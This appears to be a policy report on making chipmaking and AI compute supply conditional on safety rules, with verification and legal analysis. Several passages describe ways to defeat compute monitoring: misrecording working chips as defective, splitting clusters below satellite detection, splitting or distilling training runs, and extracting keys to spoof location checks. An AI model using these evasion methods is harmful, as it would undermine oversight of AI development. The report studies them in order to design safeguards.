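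The United States enriched uranium by a method that was hard to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains that the method needed huge plants and enormous amounts of electricity, so only rich and technically advanced countries could use it. The American monopoly lasted roughly until centrifuges gave smaller countries a cheaper way to enrich uranium. Anyone judging how secure a chokepoint is should therefore ask whether a different technology could do the job, as well as whether a rival could copy the existing one.

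Centrifuges also became easier to make over time. Strong materials and precise machine tools spread through ordinary industry, while the basic centrifuge changed little, so a country 20 years behind could eventually build a machine from the 1960s. Buyers could split orders among many firms, none of which had to know what it was helping to build. A few experienced people could carry much of the essential knowledge with them.

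A bomb programme can also succeed with inefficient equipment that often breaks down, because it needs only a small amount of material, once, and its government doesn't mind paying ten times the market price. Argentina's and South Africa's enrichment plants show how different this is from running a business. South Africa's pilot plant made enough uranium for six bombs, but its commercial plant could not compete with foreign suppliers.

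Lithography shares some of these weaknesses. Many of its parts come from firms with other customers, and engineers can change jobs. But a chipmaker has to print billions of features correctly, on thousands of wafers a day, at a price its customers will pay. Meanwhile, ASML keeps improving the machines its competitors use. A government could pay for slow and wasteful production of chips for its own AI projects, as it would for a bomb, but it would still need a great many chips and have to replace them every few years.

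## What could the conditions require, and how would compliance be checked?

Conditions on chipmaking machines would have to pass from the fab to the chip designer, then the data centre and finally the AI developer. Inspectors could already count chips fairly well at the fab, and they may soon be able to check remotely which country a chip is in. It is much harder to find out what a developer is computing, and some of the methods that would do it best don't exist yet.

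### How the conditions would pass down the chain

If each company in the chain from ASML to OpenAI had to police its own customer, it would have a commercial reason to ignore violations. Every contract could instead give the same outside inspectorate the right to enter sites and see records. Nvidia, for example, would have to stop supplying Oracle if the inspectorate found Oracle in breach, but it wouldn't have to carry out the investigation.

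Each contract should also make a company responsible only for what it can see or control. The table shows one way to divide the duties. Its last column mostly follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in which Samar Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on computing.

| Company | What it would promise | What inspectors could see | What it could hide | How ready the checks are |
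|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Report output, admit auditors and supply only approved customers | Wafers, test records and shipments | Working chips recorded as defective | Inspectors could start now; full production accounting needs some preparation |
| Chip designer | Register every chip and add location or usage checks | Serial numbers and the chips' replies | A stolen key that lets another device answer for a chip | Registers and location software are close; secure usage meters need years of research |
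| Data centre | Declare its clusters and large customers | Buildings, power use, chips and billing records | Small undeclared sites, or the purpose of a job | Inspections and records work now; checking the computing itself works only with honest operators |
| Developer | Stay under a computing limit or pass safety tests | Declared training runs and test results | Split runs, or a different model from the one tested | Reporting works now; technical proof needs research |

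### Inside the fab

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab stays under a production limit or makes only authorised designs. They would have to tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same fab. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, this is fairly easy at present because AI chips come with a lot of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

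A foundry could also screen its customers long before production. Chip designers need a process design kit, which is a set of files describing what a particular fab can make, and design software from a few companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests limiting these tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. An advanced chip usually takes more than a year to design, so an unapproved customer would learn early that it could not get its chip made. A designer could still lie about what a chip was for, so inspectors would sometimes have to take apart a finished chip and compare it with the approved design.

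Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections. This omission seems strange, because Ansari reports that inspections need some further research but no fundamentally new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, so inspectors at a few known plants could cover almost all new frontier AI chips.

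Chipmakers would probably object most to revealing their yield, the share of chips that work, because customers could use it to bargain over prices. Inspectors need to know the yield, but they could read the records on site and report only the number of finished chips.

### How many chips could a fab hide?

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for one type of AI processor, which measures 800 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and holds about 60 complete processors. Its area, about 70,700 square millimetres, equals that of 88 processors, but some of it is lost at the round edge. The fab tests all the complete processors and finds that 70 percent work. Two working processors go into each accelerator, the finished package that also contains the memory.

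| Step | Calculation | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 × 12 | 120,000 |
| Processors on them | 120,000 × 60 | 7.2 million |
| Working processors | 7.2 million × 70% | 5.04 million |
| Accelerators expected | 5.04 million ÷ 2 | 2.52 million |
| Accelerators that a 2 percent error could conceal | 2.52 million × 2% | 50,400 |

The fab could hide more by lying about its yield. If it reported 68 percent instead of 70, 144,000 working processors would go unreported, enough for 72,000 accelerators.

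The importance of 50,400 missing accelerators depends on what the conditions are meant to prevent. Suppose each is only as fast as an H100 and performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. The next table shows how many a developer would need to reach three computing limits in 100 days. The lowest limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, the middle one from the EU's AI Act and the highest from the 2023 American executive order that Trump revoked.

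| Limit on one training run | Accelerators needed for 100 days | Secret clusters that 50,400 could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 290 | 174 |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 | 17 |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 29,000 | 1 |

The IAEA's measure of the plutonium needed for one bomb, a "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms. A plant's plutonium accounts never balance exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an error of around 1 percent at a reprocessing plant. If the plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore check the accounts more than once a year, watch the plant with cameras and stay on site.

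So a 2 percent error at this fab would be about as serious under the EU's threshold as a 1 percent error at a large reprocessing plant. But inspectors should be able to count chips much more accurately than plutonium, which is dissolved in acid at a reprocessing plant. Processors are separate objects that the fab tests one by one, so a gap of 2 percent would mean that somebody had lost, stolen or misreported chips.

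The easiest way to cheat would be to record working processors as defective and sell them secretly. Inspectors could prevent much of this by requiring the fab to keep its rejects, then retesting a random sample and watching the rest be shredded. Comparing reported yields with past ones would be less helpful, because yields can change by much more than two percentage points while a fab is learning to make a new chip.

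Memory offers an independent check because it comes from other companies, whereas TSMC could falsify its own records for the processors and packaging. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 50,400 hidden ones would need 403,200 stacks. A chipmaker that cheated would need help from a memory maker or a secret stock of memory. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* recommend monitoring memory production as well as processors, packaging and server assembly.

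An employee might also report the fraud. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of AI agreement, including limits on chip production. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Similar rewards could go to people who report false production records.

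### Registering and locating chips

A register of serial numbers would link the fab's records to the data centre's. If 1,000 chips left the packaging plant and only 950 reached the data centre, inspectors would know which 50 to look for. Ansari considers such a register feasible in the near term.

The designer could also build in a way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer.

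Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart point out that the main weakness is the secret key. If smugglers could extract it, they could leave a cheap device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shanghai.

The method is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but an inspector would have to visit to confirm that it is in a declared data centre rather than a secret one in the next suburb.

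The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

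Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted a chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and location signals as possible mechanisms. Statements are weaker evidence than location signals, because a smuggler can sign a false statement much more easily than fake a signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. Surprise visits would be much better, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day or move chips out of sight.

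The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks could create new vulnerabilities in the chips. This is a reasonable concern, though a function that only answers location requests would let a hacker do much less than one that can shut the chip down.

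By December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. That morning, an advocate in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, which now looks low.

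Nvidia has already begun to set its own conditions. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the location and identity of chips, but it gave no start date. The software so far monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips.

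Nvidia also makes neoclouds hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). This is a real flow-down condition, although its purpose is to stop smuggling, and it shows that a supplier can ask for a lot when chips are scarce. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners worried that the new American export rules would slow business, but told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get chips.

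Location checks don't reveal what a chip is doing, so designers could add a meter that counts its operations and a licence that the owner must renew. RAND has described a scheme in which a chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed when the licence ran out. Current chips count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, so an owner might be able to falsify the counts.

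Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so chips with meters would not be common for about five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

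Ansari recommends holding both kinds of device to the standard that the IAEA uses for its seals, which is that tampering must leave traces an inspector can find. The devices don't have to be impossible to break, because a government with a good laboratory could open and alter one chip but couldn't secretly do this to thousands. The greater risk is that a government would put a hidden flaw in the design or the production line, which would affect every chip.

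### Checking data centres

A data centre would declare how many chips it has and who its large customers are. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill their customers.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. The 50,400 accelerators from the example would draw about 50 megawatts if they used as much power as H100s, so satellites could find them if they were all at one site. But the owner could divide them among six sites of 8,400 each, and each site would draw less than the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to a particular company. It makes sense to start counting new chips at the fab soon, because each year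 of unmonitored production adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

Even at a declared site, inspectors may not be able to tell what the chips are doing. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs. But the operators in those tests were not trying to fool it, and Ansari found no systematic study of what happens when they do.

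Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to account for the time the chips spend working. The data centre declares its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the unverified chip time must be too little for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95 percent of that, the other 3.6 million chip-hours are still enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is half the EU's threshold but five times the limit in MIRI's treaty, so a stricter limit requires much more thorough inspections.

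Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. For example, chips in groups of 128 might have fast links to each other but only slow links outside the group. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they could not easily train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart find this approach promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment. But it may not stay useful, because developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

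If inspectors can't rule out that chips are doing forbidden work, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is the most reliable and most expensive check available.

Governments have started with the simpler question of who the customers are. Under an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data centre abroad needs a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Centres already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. A safety condition could adapt this rule by making data centres report any customer who rents more than a certain amount of computing power, wherever the customer is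 based.

A customer could get around such a rule by renting from several companies. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden this by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Data centres would have to report jobs to a single office that could add them together.

### What developers would promise

At the end of the supply chain, a developer could promise to register every training run above an agreed size and to let outsiders test the model before anyone uses it. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But developers report those totals themselves, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

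A developer can also avoid a limit on training without lying. It could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. It could also improve an existing model with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original, or let a finished model use more computing to answer each question. The condition should therefore cover models that a developer uses only internally, and should count the computing used for every model that contributed to the final one.

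Researchers have proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run. The developer regularly saves the state of the model and records the training data. Inspectors then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether they get the same result. They would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Ansari says the method still needs research.

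In a safety test, the tester has to know that the model on the test computer is the one the developer will use, and the developer doesn't want the tester to copy it. Secure areas on some chips can help with both problems. But Scher and Thiergart warn that researchers may be unable to measure many important properties of a model, however good the security is. A supplier could reasonably require that a named outside body carry out agreed tests and publish the results. That requirement would be easier to enforce than a promise that the model is "safe".

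### Supercomputers in the 1980s

Governments have put conditions on computer sales before. In the 1980s American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and their governments worried that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The United States required a security plan for sales to sensitive destinations. The buyer could use the machine only for approved work, had to keep records of who used it and for what, and had to admit inspectors. It could not resell the machine without American consent.

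India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 for weather forecasting. After long negotiations, the United States allowed it to buy a less powerful model, the X-MP/14, for a forecasting centre in New Delhi, and restricted how the machine could be used and who could access it. In 1988 India set up an organisation called C-DAC to build its own supercomputers. By 1991 C-DAC had produced the PARAM 8000, which combined many ordinary processors from a British company.

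The Cray was much easier to watch than a modern data centre because it was a single machine in one room, had one main purpose and depended on the manufacturer's engineers. Even so, inspectors could not easily judge what a program was for, since weather forecasters and bomb designers both simulate the movement of fluids. Congress later required visits to check on fast computers in certain countries, and GAO found in 1998 that these visits could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Location checks on AI chips likewise cannot show how the chips are used.

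Ordinary computers also became faster so quickly that the United States had to keep raising the speed at which its controls applied. A condition that names a fixed amount of computing should therefore include a date for revising that amount. For AI, the revision might have to lower the amount, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing.

### Security terms for chips abroad

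The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt so far to attach conditions to AI chip sales. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips each, but a company in one of these countries that met American security standards could apply for special status, which would let it buy up to 320,000 over two years. The standards covered physical security, protection against hackers, staff vetting and regular reports. Large American cloud companies could get a broader permit if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country.

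This was a fairly pure form of conditional supply, since a buyer who accepted the terms could get about six times as many chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody knows whether buyers would have accepted the terms or whether officials could have checked compliance.

Trump's officials have since negotiated with individual buyers instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department gave few details. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, so a buyer may change its existing operations as well as its plans if the offer is good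 enough.

Conditions can also be strict enough to end sales. The licences for selling H200 chips to China came with "Know Your Customer" rules, which Nvidia reportedly resisted, according to Finviz's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (2026). By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the chips in China.

These agreements were meant to keep chips and models away from China. They required records, inspections and named customers, which a safety condition would also need, but none seems to have required the buyer to test its AI models or limit their training. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between refusing a sale and risking diversion. Chip companies might find safety checks more attractive for the same reason.

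### Matching the response to the breach

Suppose chips for one AI developer make up 3 percent of a fab's output. If the developer trained a forbidden model and ASML stopped servicing the fab in response, other customers would bear 97 percent of the lost production. The threat would be more credible and much fairer if the company closest to the violation had to act first, and companies further up the supply chain stepped in only if that company refused.

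| Breach | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A developer exceeds the limit or refuses a test | The data centre stops the run and suspends the developer's access | The chip designer stops supplying the data centre |
| A data centre hides chips or keeps inspectors out | The chip designer withholds new chips and support | The fab stops making AI chips for a designer that keeps supplying the data centre |
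| A chip designer sells unregistered chips | The fab reduces or stops that designer's AI orders | ASML holds back new machines from a fab that keeps filling the orders |
| A fab's records don't add up | Inspectors recount, and the fab pays for each missing chip | ASML holds back new machines and upgrades |
| A fab shuts out inspectors or makes AI chips in secret | ASML holds back new machines and upgrades | ASML stops service at that fab, but not at the chipmaker's others |

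Under this arrangement, ASML would stop servicing a chipmaker's machines only because of something the chipmaker itself had done. ASML's engineers would keep servicing TSMC's machines even if OpenAI broke a promise. But TSMC could lose access to new machines if it chose to keep making chips for a designer it knew had broken the rules.

The first responses to a developer's breach have to be fast, because the 50,400 hidden accelerators could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, and the developer could then copy the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two kinds of enforcement to two ways of collecting tax. An employer withholds payroll tax before paying the worker, while the tax office may spend years pursuing other debts. For large training runs, the equivalent of withholding would be a rule that the data centre can't start a job until the inspectorate has approved it.

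Inspectors should be more patient about missing chips. If a country had a million registered chips and 99.5 percent responded to the location check on a given day, 5,000 would be unaccounted for. Most would probably be broken, switched off or in transit. But 5,000 chips are enough to exceed the EU's threshold in about two months, so inspectors could not ignore them. They should ask the owner for an explanation, visit within days and count the chips before anyone imposes a penalty.

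When a fab can't account for all the accelerators it has made, a charge would do less harm than any cut-off. The chipmaker could pay a deposit when it bought its machines and lose part of it for each missing accelerator. If the charge were $60,000, twice an assumed price of $30,000, 50,400 missing accelerators would cost the chipmaker about $3 billion. It would have a strong reason to guard its rejected chips and watch its staff, and its customers would still get all their chips. The charge would not deter a government that wanted a secret cluster and could pay on the chipmaker's behalf, so a fab that repeatedly had large, unexplained gaps should also lose access to new machines.

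Suppliers can also impose penalties milder than a cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Losing that status would be embarrassing and inconvenient, but the company could keep running its chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. A contract could extend that right to chips whose owner refuses an inspection, much as American nuclear agreements let the United States demand its goods back.

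Remote shutdown of the chips themselves would be more precise than any of these, because it could stop one cluster without affecting its neighbours. But the hardware is not ready, and many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could switch off. They might accept it more readily if several governments had to agree to use the switch. Ansari notes that people have suggested this, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

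## Who has the power to impose the conditions, and who could block them?

The Dutch and American governments can each stop ASML from exporting EUV machines, so either could require a chipmaker to accept safety conditions before receiving one. ASML could also put conditions in its own contracts, but EU competition law makes that risky. However, the United States can retaliate against the Netherlands, China can retaliate against both, and a Dutch licence does not directly bind American AI companies.

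### ASML acting alone

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. ASML clearly has one because it is the only seller of EUV machines. The article's examples of abuse include making a contract depend on "supplementary obligations" that, by their nature or according to commercial usage, have no connection with the contract's subject.

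Some safety conditions would pass this test more easily than others. A clause that keeps a machine in a declared fab is close to the export rules ASML must already follow. A clause that lets inspectors count AI chips at least concerns what the machine produces. But a clause that obliges TSMC to have Nvidia require its customers to test their models has very little to do with lithography. If more suppliers followed Nvidia in demanding customer lists, though, ASML could argue that such terms had become normal commercial usage.

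ASML could also argue that its condition was objectively necessary for safety, but a 1991 judgment against Hilti, a maker of nail guns, weakens that argument. Hilti refused to sell its cartridges unless customers bought its nails too, and it said rival nails were dangerous. The court answered that Britain had product safety laws and officials to enforce them, and that it was not a dominant company's job to get rid of products it considered unsafe.

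Hilti made money from its safety argument because it sold the nails. ASML would gain nothing from inspections of AI chips, so a court might find its motives more believable. ASML could add that no public authority yet checks most of the world's AI training, but a court could reply that governments, rather than a machine maker, should fill that gap.

The case would need some connection with the EU, where ASML sells very little. Intel's EUV fab in Ireland would probably provide one. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or about €3.3 billion for ASML in 2025. Chipmakers could also sue, and South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have their own laws against abuse by dominant companies.

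A joint condition would be riskier still, because competitors who agree on terms of sale may break European and American cartel law. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would need a joint condition because they have rivals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering endangers the public. Nuclear suppliers avoided this legal problem because governments, not companies, agreed on the conditions.

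EU rules let the Commission reassure ASML in advance by declaring, in the public interest, that Article 102 does not apply to a particular practice. A government order would protect ASML better, because the EU's courts don't hold a company responsible for conduct that national law requires.

ASML does not seem to have taken a public position on AI safety conditions. Its recent complaints are about losing sales in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Fouquet gave a similar warning in November. Their argument would be weaker against a safety condition, because a buyer could keep its supplier by complying. Even so, ASML is unlikely to volunteer to make demands of customers it is lobbying to keep.

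### What a Dutch licence could require

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 lists goods with both civilian and military uses. A company needs its national government's permission to export anything on the list outside the EU. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines.

Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the list covers them only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Under the list's formula, the feature size is the wavelength multiplied by 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light. For an immersion machine that gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The list therefore did not cover these machines, although in practice they can print features of about 38 nanometres.

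Governments normally update the list of export-controlled goods through international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a change. But Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a single EU country control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this for newer immersion lithography machines in September 2023 and for two older models a year later.

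Officials can attach conditions to an export licence and can suspend or revoke it later. When deciding whether to grant one, they must consider foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that someone will divert the goods. The EU's top court has read "public security" broadly. In a 1995 case about an industrial furnace bound for Libya, it accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can threaten a country's security.

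Under Dutch law, officials may use a power only for the purpose for which they received it. They could easily defend a condition that inspectors count AI chips to make sure none reach a hostile military. They would have more trouble defending a condition that every developer publish safety tests, because they would have to argue that an AI system out of control anywhere in the world would endanger the Netherlands. That argument is reasonable, but no court seems to have considered it.

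A bigger problem is that ASML doesn't need an individual licence to supply fabs in the United States, Japan and a few other close partner countries. A general EU authorisation already permits exports of most listed goods to these countries, including EUV machines.

| Location of the fab | Permission ASML needs for a new EUV machine | Could The Hague attach a safety condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and South Korea (TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix) | A Dutch licence | Yes |
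| United States and Japan (Intel, Micron, TSMC's American fabs) | The general EU authorisation | Only if the EU narrowed that authorisation |
| Ireland (Intel) | None, because the machine stays in the EU | Not through export law |
| China | A Dutch licence, which the government refuses | Yes, if it were willing to sell |

The Dutch government could therefore impose the conditions on the fabs that make most of today's AI chips. But a chipmaker that disliked the conditions could install its next machines in Arizona, because exports to the United States need no individual Dutch licence. The same would be true of Musk's Terafab, the factory that Maheshwari and Barten mainly had in mind, if he built it in the United States.

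Export rules cover listed parts and software, but the EU regulation controls technical help from engineers only in special cases, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. So the Netherlands would probably need a new national law to impose conditions on ordinary repairs to chipmaking machines.

### Why Brussels cannot decide alone

The EU controls trade policy, but its treaties leave national security to each member country. The Dual-Use Regulation reflects both principles by having the EU write the common rules and national officials apply them. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives a practical reason for this division: export controls depend on intelligence, which national services hold, and on closeness to the companies concerned.

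Poitiers and Schenk see advantages in deciding at EU level, because a foreign government could no longer put all its pressure on one country. They suggest a compromise modelled on the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. National governments would still decide, but they would share information and consult each other, and the Commission would give opinions on cases that affect several countries.

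The EU could go further and add AI safety to the regulation. That would take a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In principle those governments could outvote the Netherlands, but they would still depend on Dutch officials to license and check ASML's exports, so a rule that the Dutch government opposed would be hard to apply.

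The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict exports collectively if a foreign country uses trade to pressure it into a policy choice. The EU might be able to use this power to withhold European chipmaking equipment in a dispute with the United States, but could not use it to impose safety rules on buyers who had not coerced anyone.

### Would trade law get in the way?

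The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids members from restricting exports except by taxing them. It also forbids them from treating one member worse than another. A Dutch condition that applied to Taiwan but not to the United States could break both rules.

The treaty has an exception for action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but it covers only certain situations, including supplying armed forces and a war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments don't have the final say on whether such an emergency exists, because a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could check. Nuclear suppliers can use the exception more easily because it names nuclear materials.

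A ban on machines for military chipmakers would fit the exception fairly well. A condition meant to prevent accidents with civilian AI might fit better under a separate exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The country would then have to show that it was not discriminating arbitrarily, so applying the same inspections in Taiwan, Texas and Ireland would help.

Trade law is unlikely to stop a determined government. China brought a WTO case against American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place. The WTO's appeal court has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block a final ruling by appealing. The EU and China have agreed on a substitute for that court in disputes between them, which makes the Netherlands somewhat more exposed to a Chinese complaint than the United States.

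### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States can control some goods that never enter its territory. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), a product made abroad may need an American export licence if its maker used American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment was made with them. The government chooses which buyers, goods and destinations the rule covers. In 2020 it applied the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, which relied on American tools, stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers.

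Under a separate rule, American law normally applies to a product when American components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations, but the government can lower the threshold to zero. Either rule would cover ASML's machines, because ASML's San Diego division builds their EUV light source, and many of their other parts contain chips made with American technology.

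So far Washington has mostly threatened to use this power. Casteels notes that the Netherlands withdrew the export licence for EUV machines bound for China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. The United States introduced its own controls in October 2022 and then pressed its allies to follow. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its controls in July 2023, and the Dutch rules took effect that September.

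The Netherlands also tightened its export controls in 2024 to regain licensing authority from the United States, which in October 2023 had claimed control over sales of two older ASML immersion machines to certain Chinese fabs. Once the Netherlands required licences for those models, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States extended the FDPR to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own.

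American officials could use the same powers to demand safety conditions. They have already set conditions on the supply of chipmaking equipment, although the purpose was to keep the tools from Chinese chipmakers. Under the "validated end-user" programme, approved fabs in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, could import American tools without a separate licence for each shipment if they kept records and accepted visits. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end this status for those fabs, and it later gave the two companies yearly approvals instead.

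The United States could not use export law to impose conditions on fabs at home, because a machine that Intel already has in Arizona is no longer being exported. Congress would have to pass a domestic law.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would turn the pressure on allies into a legal deadline. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill aims to close the gaps through which China buys advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States, mainly ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

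The U.S. Senate's version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days from the law's passage to list the equipment and Chinese fabs it covers. Meanwhile, they would ask allies to refuse exports of that equipment to China, and to refuse both exports and servicing for the listed fabs. After 150 days, they would have to certify, for each supplier country, either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to that country's equipment and deny licences for servicing it at the listed fabs.

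The bill would apply American controls to any foreign product with any American content, which includes nearly everything ASML builds. An ally could end the American controls by adopting its own. If the ally later weakened its controls, the United States would have to restore its own within 60 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a less strict version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

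| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Needs a licence, which officials would deny | Needs a licence, apparently with a presumption of denial |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt from the countrywide export ban | Exempt from the countrywide export ban |

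The House substitute would expire after five years. Its broad definition of servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could need a licence to talk a Chinese customer through a fault by phone.

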